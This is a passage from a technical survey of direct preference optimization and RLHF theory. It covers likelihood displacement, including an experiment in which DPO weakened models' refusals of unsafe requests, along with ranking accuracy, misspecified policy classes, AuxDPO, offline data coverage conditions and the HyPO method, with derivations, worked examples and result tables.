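In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. The experiment used only one example, and each response had only one token, so the earlier explanations are not necessary causes. Results were similar for base models without the supervised stage and for IPO.

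For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred response and H_l the sum over the rejected one. The *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model they tested, the higher a subset's score, the more severe the displacement. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the preferred responses gained probability.

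### When safety training reduces refusals

Displacement was most harmful when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model before training it. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to other responses and used a reward model to break ties. The starting models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

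DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The falls on held-out prompts were similar. The usual tradeoff between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result, because nothing in the training data rewarded compliance over refusal. Refusal rates also fell when the models were trained only on pairs of refusals, and when they were trained only on pairs of compliant answers.

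Razin and colleagues then filtered the data, using a version of CHES that divides each sum of embeddings by the length of its response. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, most of which contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Running DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised them, but the rates fell again when more were kept.

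The filter is a convincing test of the explanation, but it is less clearly useful as a remedy because it discards at least 85% of the data. In this experiment, a developer could also have used the judge's labels to drop pairs whose answers were both of the same type. The score would be more valuable where no such labels exist, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps in general instruction-following.

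The other common remedy changes the loss. *Smaug* (2024), by Pal and colleagues, introduced DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. Pal and colleagues suspected that displacement came from pairs that differ in only a few characters or words, but Razin and colleagues found that this kind of similarity did not predict it in their datasets. Several groups instead add a supervised term that rewards the preferred response's log-probability. Theorists also justify this term as a guard against poor coverage. In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term kept refusal rates from falling, but filtering led to higher rates.

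All these experiments date from 2024 and used models with at most eight billion parameters. Razin and colleagues do not claim that harmful displacement always occurs. They note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that the displaced probability often goes to acceptable answers.

### When the fall is correct

A good policy sometimes has to make preferred responses less likely. The closed-form optimal policy lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β log Z(x). If annotators compare two mediocre answers while the model can produce a better one, both should become less likely.

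Song and colleagues construct a case in which DPO does this correctly. The three responses have features y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (½, ½) and y₃ = (0, 1). The reward and the policy's scores are both linear in the features, and the reference policy is uniform. Annotators compare only y₁ and y₂. The paper prints the reward weights as (10, 1), but its conclusion holds only if they are (1, 10). The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, and the best response is y₃, which the annotators never compared.

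With unlimited labels, the comparisons show that the reward of y₂ is 4.5 higher than that of y₁. Since y₂ lies halfway between the other two responses, any linear reward must put y₃ another 4.5 above y₂. At β = 1, DPO gives y₃ a probability of 0.989. The probability of the preferred response y₂ falls from 0.333 to 0.011, as the optimal policy requires, but DPO-Positive would penalize this fall.

They also simulated a larger problem, with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The preferred responses became less likely, while the best response, which appeared in no comparison, became more likely. A two-stage method with a reward model and online training had the same effect, so falling likelihoods are not unique to DPO. When they removed the shared features and gave each of 500 responses an independent reward, DPO still moved probability to the half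 of the responses outside the data, but the comparisons no longer gave any information about the quality of those responses.

The invented "Yes", "No" and "Never" example has nearly the same geometry as Song and colleagues' construction. In both, the preferred response lies on a line between the rejected response and a third one, and training moves probability past the preferred response to the third. The line measures agreement in the invented example and quality in Song and colleagues' construction. The comparisons alone cannot distinguish these cases because they contain no judgement of the third response. A fall in the preferred response's likelihood therefore does not show by itself whether training has gone wrong, but it is a reason to check what the model now generates.

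### Why the model may still rank the pair wrongly

DPO can also fail to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues measure this by *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs for which π(y_w|x) ≥ π(y_l|x). Unlike contextual preference accuracy, it ignores the reference policy. This failure differs from displacement, since in Razin and colleagues' experiments the preferred response often remained more likely than the rejected one while both lost probability.

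Chen and colleagues tested publicly available models on up to 1,000 comparisons from each of several datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Most of the preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. They also calculated the ideal accuracy, which a model would reach if it optimized the objective perfectly, treating the share α of raters who chose the preferred response as the true win rate. The table shows results on the AlpacaFarm validation set. The ideal accuracy depends on β, so the table gives its median over a range of β values.

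| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Length explains some of the gap. Each extra token lowers a response's probability, and annotators tend to prefer longer responses, so accuracies below 50% are unsurprising. The ideal figures may also be too high. As with a single label, when all the raters of a pair agree, α is 1 and the optimal odds are infinite, even if a larger group would have been split. But the length-normalised accuracies are still barely better than guessing.

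Chen and colleagues identify the reference model as the main cause. Let G be the log of how many times likelier the rejected response is than the preferred one under the reference policy. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the margin h exceeds G, and by then the DPO loss on the pair has fallen to −log σ(βG). G can easily be large for responses of several hundred tokens. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer has G = 50. At β = 0.1, the loss must then fall from 0.693 to 0.007 before the order changes. By that point the pair's weight in the gradient has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair has little effect on training even though the model still ranks it wrongly.

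Chen and colleagues prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be nearly impossible to correct, and they found that DPO rarely corrected them in practice. The infinite margin that a single label implies would have corrected every misranked pair in the training data, so ordinary training evidently stops far short of that limit. Overfitting can still do harm before the limit, because a margin of 13.9 is already too large for a pair that is nearly tied.

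A correct policy can also rank a pair in the wrong order. With a true win rate of 0.8 and β = 0.1, the correct margin of 13.9 leaves the order unchanged whenever G is larger than that. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own responses rose together early in training, while the policy was close to the reference, but became anti-correlated once the policy had moved too far away.

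## DPO when the model cannot represent the true reward

Some of DPO's errors remain no matter how many labels a developer collects. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case in which annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and every win rate is known without error, yet DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward. This happens because the policy has too few parameters to express the true reward.

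### Where the derivation needs every distribution

The derivation of DPO brings KL(π ‖ π*) to zero by setting π equal to the closed-form optimum π*, which is possible only if the policy class contains π*. Only a class that contains every distribution is guaranteed to contain π* whatever the annotators' reward is.

In a smaller policy class, the best policy is the one with the smallest average divergence from π*. Its implicit reward generally differs from the true reward by more than a prompt-dependent constant. The step that solves for the reward then fails, and DPO and RLHF can have different solutions.

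A reward function assigns a number to each of the m possible prompt-response pairs, so it is a point in m-dimensional space. As the policy's d parameters vary, its implicit rewards form a surface with at most d dimensions. Because d is far smaller than m, most reward functions lie off this surface. The claim in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the implicit form loses no generality is therefore correct only for an unrestricted policy.

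Training further narrows the class of policies a model can learn. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists early stopping, weight decay, dropout and machine precision among the constraints that the derivations of DPO and IPO ignore. If a developer trains for one epoch at a fixed learning rate, the effective class contains only the policies that the updates in that epoch can reach. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) respond in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* by rederiving DPO from a simple Gaussian estimation problem.

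Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to favour the preferred response in every pair. A tabular policy with exact win rates doesn't need this condition, because DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum even when it still favours the worse response.

### DPO as a weighted projection

Let n(x,y,y′) be the number of times annotators compare y with y′ on prompt x. Let p* be the true win rate and p_r the win rate that a reward r predicts through the Bradley-Terry formula. The first proposition of Gopalan and colleagues states that minimising the expected DPO loss gives the implicit reward

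r_DPO = argmin over r in R_β of Σ n(x,y,y′) KL( p*(y beats y′ | x) ‖ p_r(y beats y′ | x) ),

where R_β is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express. The proof takes one line. The expected logistic loss on a pair is this divergence plus the entropy of the annotators' choices, and the entropy doesn't depend on the policy.

The counts affect the result only if no reward in R_β equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues described the same dependence for preferences that violate Bradley-Terry. Here the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, but the policy class cannot represent the true reward.

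The surface R_β is usually curved, which makes the projection hard to analyse. Gopalan and colleagues therefore study large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference. With θ₀ for the reference policy's parameters, the implicit reward near θ₀ is approximately linear:

β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ≈ β ∇log π_ref(y|x) · (θ − θ₀).

Multiplying β by ten makes the surface ten times larger without changing its shape or moving the true reward. The part of the surface near the solution therefore looks flatter, as the ground does on a larger planet. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as stretching in their conference slides. The parameters move a distance of order 1/β, and the error of the approximation is also of order 1/β.

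### Preference reversal with perfect data

The example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform, with θ = 0. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of θ makes both A and B more likely than C, although both have higher true rewards.

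| Comparison | True reward gap | Gap the policy can express |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | βθ |
| B over C | 2 | −βθ |
| A over B | −1 | 2βθ |

Fitting the comparison of A with C requires a positive θ, and fitting the other two requires a negative one. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73.1% of them, and in the limit DPO matches that rate by setting βθ = 1. At β = 10 this gives θ = 0.1 and probabilities of about 0.367 for A, 0.301 for B and 0.332 for C. The expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.968. B, the best response, is now the least likely, and the policy ranks A above it, against the annotators' preference.

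The data are unlimited, the annotators' noise follows Bradley-Terry, and θ = 0.1 exactly minimises the loss, so scarce labels, odd annotators and the optimiser can't explain this result. It is also worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, because B loses probability while A, which annotators like less, gains it.

DPO can move in the wrong direction even with less lopsided comparisons. If annotators compare A with B as often as B with C, this happens once they compare A with C more than about 3.65 times as often as either other pair. Gopalan and colleagues simulated 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 each of A with B and B with C. DPO ended at θ = 0.40, with an expected reward of 1.895 on the scale used here. IPO and DPO-Positive also moved in the wrong direction, to θ = 0.10. With 10 comparisons of every pair, DPO ended at θ = −0.43 and the expected reward rose to 2.17.

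### Two-stage RLHF as a natural-gradient step

RLHF can't lower the average reward like this if its reward model is accurate and its second stage finds the best policy in the class. The inequality behind Song and colleagues' bound shows that the gain in average reward over the reference policy is then at least β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

To locate the RLHF solution for large β, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the expected reward by its slope at θ₀ and the KL divergence by ½(θ−θ₀)ᵀF(θ−θ₀). F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which describes how quickly the divergence grows as the parameters move in each direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives

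θ* = θ₀ + (1/β) F⁻¹ g,  where g = E[ r(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ],

with the average over the reference policy's own responses (and a pseudo-inverse if F has no inverse). The vector g is the ordinary policy gradient. Multiplying it by F⁻¹ gives the *natural gradient*, the direction that earns the most reward for a given KL divergence rather than for a given change in the parameters. The formula describes where the second stage should end, not the route that PPO takes.

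In the example, the gradients of the log-probabilities at θ = 0 are 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. So F = 2/3, g = (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3, and θ* = −1/(2β). At β = 10, θ* is −0.05, which raises B's probability to 0.350 and the expected reward to 2.017. C's reward does not affect θ*, because a small change in θ leaves C's probability almost unchanged. DPO's answer, by contrast, depends almost entirely on the gap between A and C.

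Near the reference, both methods project the true reward onto the same flat surface, but they measure distance differently. RLHF weights the squared error on each response by its probability under the reference policy, whereas DPO weights pairs by how often annotators compared them. The two nearly agree if both responses in each pair come independently from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small. In the example, such sampling would make the three pairs equally common, and DPO's θ of −0.43 is indeed close to the −0.50 that the RLHF formula gives at β = 1. The counterexample thus depends on a developer choosing comparisons in some other way. (In the paper's general set-up the responses come from the reference policy, but the propositions treat the counts as fixed numbers.)

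DPO can lower the expected reward even with equal counts. If the reference policy is instead at θ₀ = 2, A has probability 0.87, B 0.02 and C 0.12. With equal counts and β = 1, DPO lowers θ to 1.57. Most of the probability that A loses goes to C, and the expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87.

The contrast also somewhat favors RLHF, because it assumes an accurate reward model. A reward model with the same single parameter would have the same error as DPO. And if annotators never compare B with anything, even a large reward model is trained without direct evidence about B.

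### AuxDPO

Many different rewards lead to the same local RLHF policy, since the reward enters the formula only through g. Adding an amount δ(x,y) to the reward of each response changes nothing if

E[ δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0.

The functions δ that satisfy this equation form a *null space*. In the example it contains any change to C's reward and any equal change to the rewards of A and B. Gopalan and colleagues use this freedom in a method called AuxDPO. It gives each response an extra trainable number δ, restricts these numbers to the null space, and fits the annotators' choices with

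σ( r̂(x,y_w) + δ(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − δ(x,y_l) ),

where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward. The extra numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express.

Let δ be zero for A and B. Matching the win rates against C then requires βθ − δ_C = 1 and −βθ − δ_C = 2, so δ_C = −1.5 and βθ = −0.5. The predicted gap between A and B is 2βθ = −1, which is also correct. All three win rates fit exactly, the counts no longer affect θ, and θ equals the local RLHF solution. Some comparisons must still include B. If annotators compare only A with C, there is one equation for two unknowns, and the loss doesn't determine θ.

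Gopalan and colleagues prove that for large enough β the same holds in general, up to a small error. Their proof uses a separate δ for every possible response, which is impossible for a language model. The practical version uses one δ for each of the 2n responses in a dataset of n comparisons, and replaces the constraint with a penalty on the squared length of the average of δ(x,y)∇log π_ref(y|x).

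This change can greatly reduce the freedom in choosing δ. With m possible responses and d parameters, the null space has at least m − d dimensions, an enormous number. With only 2n numbers and d much larger than n, which the paper describes as the typical case, the constraint may leave no freedom. If the 2n gradients are linearly independent, the only solution is δ = 0, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. For large models, the implementation applies the penalty one batch at a time, adds a small term that favours larger values of δ to keep them from collapsing to zero, and caps each at 1. The extra numbers then act as bounded adjustments to each comparison, and the proof doesn't apply to this version.

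### Results on language models

The experiments used three models and two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 is a set of preference comparisons, and MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice exam questions where the correct answer counts as the preferred response. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. This table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to the starting model, after training on UltraFeedback.

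| Model | Benchmark | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench 2 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +11.3 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench 2 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

IPO beat AuxDPO in one of these cases, with a gain of 14.6% for the 1B model on MMLU-Pro. When the training data came from the benchmark itself, AuxDPO beat DPO by 6 to 11 percentage points. Gopalan and colleagues also scored the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1% after DPO, 32.6% after DPO-Positive and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain on exam questions is surprisingly large for training on general preference data, and it would be good to see another group reproduce it.

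If limited capacity causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when few parameters can change. Gopalan and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training between 25% and 100% of the parameters, and in some runs only the last layer or a small adapter inside it. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in the most restricted runs, as predicted.

None of the experiments includes two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether AuxDPO comes near the solution it is meant to reach. AuxDPO also needs gradients for individual responses, and with an 8B model it used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB or less for DPO.

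### How large β is in practice

The reversal does not depend on β being large. The gaps in the three-response example are exactly linear in θ, so when nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO ends at θ = 1/β for every β. The natural-gradient formula for RLHF is much less robust to smaller β.

| β | DPO: θ | DPO: expected reward | RLHF: θ by the formula | RLHF: exact θ | RLHF: expected reward at exact θ |
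|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.968 | −0.05 | −0.053 | 2.018 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.845 | −0.5 | −0.995 | 2.418 |
| 0.1 | 10 | just under 2 | −5 | −20 | 3.000 |

AuxDPO is designed to reach the value given by the formula. In the simulation with 50, 5 and 5 comparisons, it ended at θ = −0.50. DPO's result in that simulation matches β = 1. For that β, AuxDPO moved θ in the right direction but only about half as far as the exact RLHF optimum, giving an expected reward of 2.20 instead of 2.42.

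Developers use much smaller values of β. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) sets the KL weight between 0.0006 and 0.0025 in experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though it uses online relatives of DPO. The scale of the reward also matters, but in the earlier examples even β = 0.1 took the policy far from the reference. Developers also can't simply raise β to suit the theory, because *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds that DPO outperforms ORPO, a method with no reference policy, only with the right constraint strength.

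Gopalan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large β exists, but it depends on how smooth the network's log-probabilities are, and they give no estimate for a real model. In practice, training stops far short of the minimum of the DPO loss, so the parameters may stay closer to the reference than β suggests. The linear approximation could then be more accurate than these numbers suggest, but checking this would require measuring how log-probabilities change during training. For now, the result is best taken as proof that DPO can fail this way, with little evidence of how often it does.

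It is also unclear how much capacity real models lack. Yang and colleagues expect the gap in expressiveness to be small for overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit the data. They define the gap over the pairs in the dataset, whereas Gopalan and colleagues count every possible response, so they may both be right. Eight billion parameters could be enough to match the win rates of a few hundred thousand comparisons but far too few to express a reward for every string. If the network matches those win rates, the comparison counts stop mattering, and the remaining errors fall on responses that the annotators never compared. In the limiting case of the three-response example, DPO predicts the choice between A and C perfectly, but B loses probability even though it appears in no comparisons.

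## What offline data must cover

A DPO policy can match every win rate in its dataset and still assign probability to responses that no annotator compared. The harm this does depends on *coverage*, which is how much probability the data distribution gives to the responses a policy would produce. Poor coverage also affects reward models.

### An accurate estimate and a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in known features of the text, with annotators who follow Bradley-Terry. They show that maximum likelihood learns the reward gaps between compared responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

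root-mean-square error of the gaps over the compared pairs ≤ C √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, C is a constant, and γ shrinks as the range of possible rewards grows. But a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response can fail however large n is.

The counterexample has four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. Annotators compare response A with response B n − 1 times, and B with C once.

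| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B is worse than C but wins their one comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the model allows, about 1.36 here, because that label is the only evidence about the weight. The policy then picks A and earns 1.0 less than it would with D. The mean squared error over the compared pairs is still only about 5.6/n, because only one of the n comparisons has the wrong gap. As n grows, the expected loss settles at about 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1. In their simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimate converged but the policy did not become good.

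This setting has no KL penalty. Adding one makes the failure less severe but does not remove it. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, optimizing the fitted rewards in the table lowers the average true reward from −0.45 to −0.74.

The data contain enough information to find D, even though nobody compared D with anything. A and B differ in exactly the feature that D has, so the many comparisons of A with B determine D's reward relative to C. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient Λ, which is large when the compared pairs provide little information about the features of the best policy's responses. Here Λ is close to 1, while the same coefficient for A is about √n. A pessimistic algorithm, which lowers A's estimated reward because the estimate is uncertain, achieves a loss of order Λ√(d/n) when the range of rewards is fixed.

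They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given Λ. The proof uses prompts where one of two promising responses appears in only about 2/Λ² of the comparisons. With so few labels for that response, any method will sometimes choose the wrong response.

### Three coverage conditions

For language models, theorists usually measure coverage by a ratio of probabilities. If μ is the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison, the *coverage ratio* of a policy π at a response is π(y|x)/μ(y|x). When this ratio never exceeds C, any non-negative error satisfies

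average error over π's responses ≤ C × average error over the data.

Suppose a response makes up 1% of the data but 50% of a policy's output, a ratio of 50. A squared reward error of 1 on that response adds 0.01 to the average squared error on the data and 0.5 to the average squared error on the policy's output.

The conditions in the literature differ in which policies must satisfy the bound.

| Condition | Policies whose ratio must stay below the constant |
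|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every policy in the class |
| Local coverage | Every policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε |
| Single-policy coverage | Only the policy used as the standard of comparison, usually the optimum π* |

Global coverage is an extremely strong requirement. An unrestricted policy class includes a policy that always gives the least likely response, so the coverage constant is one divided by that response's probability. There are about 10^94 possible responses of twenty tokens, so the least likely one has probability at most 10^-94, and the constant is at least 10^94.

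A small change to a policy can produce a large ratio, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the policy makes each token 1.1 times as likely as the data distribution does, the ratio for a 100-token response is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. For a 500-token response, it is about 5 × 10^20.

These numbers can exaggerate the problem when responses share features, as D's case shows. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how widely the features vary under two policies. Its coverage constant is never larger than the maximum probability ratio and can be far smaller. But unlike the probability ratio, it relies on the features supporting the right generalisation.

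### Two covered responses and one uncovered

Song and colleagues use these conditions to separate DPO from two-stage RLHF. They assume that annotators follow Bradley-Terry, that true rewards lie between −R and R, and that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy. They also assume that DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most ε over the reference policy's responses. This last assumption favors DPO, because the Bradley-Terry loss alone determines a reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

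Song and colleagues point out that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the implicit reward is correct for every possible response, while supervised learning can at best guarantee a small average error on data like its training data.

Their counterexample relies on this difference. In the earlier example of the South African president, the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer probability 0.2 and the Zuma answer 0.8, and the optimum at β = 1 gives each 0.5. If we add a third response that has probability zero under the reference policy, it also has probability zero under the optimum.

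Suppose DPO's log-ratios for the two covered answers are both too low by 0.1. Their probabilities are then 0.5 × e^(−0.1) = 0.452 each, for a total of 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% must go to the third response. The mean squared error is only 0.01. As in the earlier example with a refusal that nobody had compared, the error doesn't change the DPO loss. But the KL penalty that DPO was supposed to enforce is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces a response that the reference policy never does.

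The same reward error of 0.1 gives a worse result at smaller β, because it makes the log-ratios too low by 0.1/β. At β = 0.1 they are too low by 1, and the third response receives 63% of the probability.

Song and colleagues conclude that whenever global coverage fails, some policy meets their accuracy assumption but has a penalised objective of minus infinity. The same construction works for IPO.

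### The guarantees for DPO and RLHF

Global coverage is enough to rule out this failure. Song and colleagues' argument has three steps, in which J(π) is the penalised objective with the true reward r*, and r̂ is the reward that a method has learned.

1. The learned policy π̂ maximises the penalised objective for r̂, so it does at least as well on that objective as π* does. Replacing r̂ with r* makes the KL terms cancel and leaves

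   J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E[ (r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)) − (r*(x,y′) − r̂(x,y′)) ],

   where y comes from π* and y′ from π̂. Any constant for the prompt cancels too.

2. An average is at most the corresponding root mean square, so it suffices to bound the mean squared error of the reward gap under π* and π̂.

3. The accuracy assumption concerns pairs from the reference policy instead. Changing the source of both responses costs at most a factor of C each, or C² for the pair, which becomes C after taking the square root.

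With the global constant, this gives

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O( C_glo √ε ).

The mean squared error ε falls in proportion to 1/n, so keeping the same guarantee when C doubles requires four times as many labels. C = 13,800 requires about 190 million times as many labels as C = 1. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also assumes global coverage in its guarantee for DPO with the usual reverse KL penalty.

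The guarantee depends on both coverage and accuracy. Gopalan and colleagues object that global coverage is not enough for DPO to find the optimal policy, because the result can depend on how often annotators compare each pair. In their three-response example, the reference policy is uniform, so no ratio can exceed 3, yet DPO lowers the average reward. This is compatible with the theorem because their one-parameter policy can't represent the true reward, so the error ε stays large however many labels there are.

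The argument for RLHF is the same until the third step. Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, which, as shown earlier, keeps the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference at or below 2R′/β. If the true reward obeys the same limit, π* lies within this distance too. Only policies in this neighbourhood then matter, and

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O( C_ε √ε_reward ), with the local constant C_ε taken at a KL divergence of 2R′/β.

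Here ε_reward is the reward model's mean squared error. Since the neighbourhood contains only some of the policies, C_ε can't be larger than C_glo.

Song and colleagues leave open whether local coverage is necessary. They conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF, because a KL penalty is too weak a substitute for pessimism. The four-response example supports this conjecture, since its data cover the best response well but the policy trained on the fitted reward still goes wrong.

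### How much of the separation survives

RLHF's advantage in this comparison depends largely on bounded rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same counterexample if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Developers usually clip rewards, which prevents this, and they could protect DPO in a similar way by constraining the policy directly.

An infinite penalty also requires a response with a reference probability of exactly zero, which never occurs in a language model because its softmax gives every token a positive probability. If the third response in the president example had a reference probability of 10^(−20) instead of zero, sending 9.5% of the output to it would raise the KL divergence from 0.22 to about 4.3, a large but finite penalty.

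A second construction from Song and colleagues works even when the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Suppose it gives some response a probability of 10^(−8), and DPO's implicit reward for that response is too high by 100 relative to all the others. The mean squared error under the reference policy is only 100² × 10^(−8) = 0.0001. But at β = 1, the trained policy produces this response almost every time. Song and colleagues use the construction to show that the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses, can also be arbitrarily large, and in this example it is at least 81. A dataset of a million comparisons sampled from the reference policy would have only about a 2% chance of including the response, so it would probably contain no evidence of the error.

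A reward model with scores between −2 and 2 cannot make an error of that size. If it scores the rare response at 2 and everything else at 0, the RLHF policy gives the response a probability of about 7 × 10^(−8) under a strong penalty (β = 1), but 0.83 under a weak one (β = 0.1). A bounded reward therefore gives good protection only when the penalty is strong.

The closed form for the optimal policy explains this. If scores lie between −R′ and R′, the RLHF policy's coverage ratio at any response is at most e^(2R′/β), however unlikely the response is under the reference policy. With R′ = 2, this limit is 55 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10^17 at β = 0.1. For DPO, the only limit is one divided by the response's reference probability. The separation therefore remains, but as a difference between two finite limits, and the RLHF limit is useful only when 2R′/β is small.

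A small KL divergence does not provide the same protection. Suppose a string of twenty tokens has a reference probability of 10^(−94), and a policy produces it 0.47% of the time while otherwise following the reference. The divergence is below 1, but the coverage ratio there is 4.7 × 10^91. For an unrestricted class, the local constant is therefore nearly as large as the global one. Song and colleagues note that such ratios can grow exponentially, so they have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also treats local coverage as a separate assumption, because a KL constraint does not by itself bound the ratio.

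The negative result shows only that the DPO loss permits a bad policy consistent with the data, not that training usually produces one. Gradient descent from the reference policy might never reach it.

### What unlabelled samples can and cannot supply

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the separation but gives a different reason for it, which is that online methods need less coverage because they can explore to find good responses missing from the data. In Song and colleagues' analysis, both methods learn from the same fixed set of human labels, and RLHF generates new text to compute the KL penalty on what the policy produces, not to explore. PPO does find responses that the reward model scores highly, but those scores may be wrong.

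Missing labels limit both DPO and RLHF. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that learns from n comparisons of responses sampled from the starting policy, including RLHF with a reward model. In the hardest cases they construct, the starting policy nearly always gives one response, while the optimal policy divides its probability almost evenly among d responses, so comparisons involving the other responses are rare. The expected divergence KL(π* ‖ π̂) of any learned policy π̂ from the optimum is at least of order C/n, up to a ceiling of order 1/d², where C is their coverage constant. In these cases, C grows exponentially with how far apart the two policies are allowed to be.

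Unlabelled samples can therefore stop a policy from drifting to responses that the data don't cover, but they can't show which of those responses are good. Kim and colleagues also prove that collecting new labels as the policy changes can improve coverage.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues turned their analysis into a training method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). In principle, a developer could give DPO the same guarantee as RLHF by discarding every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β before training. Since that is impractical, HyPO adds the divergence to the loss and minimises

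L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs from the fixed dataset. It also generates new responses from the current policy and computes log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for each. A high value means the policy makes the response much more likely than the reference does, and the update lowers that response's probability. Using the generated responses this way requires no labels, reward model or value network.

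In the president example, even a tiny λ makes a large difference. The DPO loss is the same however much probability goes to the third response, so the KL term alone determines how much it gets. If that response has a very small reference probability and λ is close to zero, HyPO's optimum gives it only about 1.25 times that probability. The KL term returns the response to roughly its reference probability regardless of its quality, which would be a mistake if the response were excellent.

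The main experiment trained small Pythia language models to summarise posts, using the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 posts, and the table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

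The difference in win rates is less certain for the 1.4B model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for both methods, than for the 2.8B model, where it was 0.4 for DPO and 1.9 for HyPO. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8B model for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO did.

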